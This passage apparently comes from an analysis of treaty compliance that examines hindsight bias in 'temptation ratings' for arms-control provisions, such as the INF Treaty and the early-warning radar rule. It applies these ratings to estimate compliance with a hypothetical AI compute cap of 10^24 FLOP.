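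Temptation ratings are also very easy to adjust to fit the outcomes. The INF Treaty is rated high here because both sides had recently deployed the missiles it banned, but one could argue that Soviet leaders no longer wanted theirs. The rule on early-warning radars is rated low because the Soviet Union could have built its radar elsewhere at some extra cost, but one could argue that avoiding this cost was the temptation. If both ratings change, states kept all nine of the low-temptation provisions and none of the five high-temptation ones. That result is too neat to believe, and probably arises because a rater who knows which promises failed can always find a reason why they were tempting to break. The people who rate temptation should therefore take the same precautions against hindsight as those who score verifiability, and nobody should do both.

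Even a rough temptation rating changes the base rate for the most ambitious AI provisions. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require developers to give up something they already do, and a state that cheated might gain a large lead, so the cap's temptation rating would be high. With a weight of 4, the earlier small-sample formula gives a compliance rate of about 40 per cent for the five tempting provisions and 81 per cent for the other nine. The cap's verifiability score alone gave 53 per cent. A forecaster who trusts the temptation ratings should start closer to 40 per cent, before correcting for undiscovered breaches.
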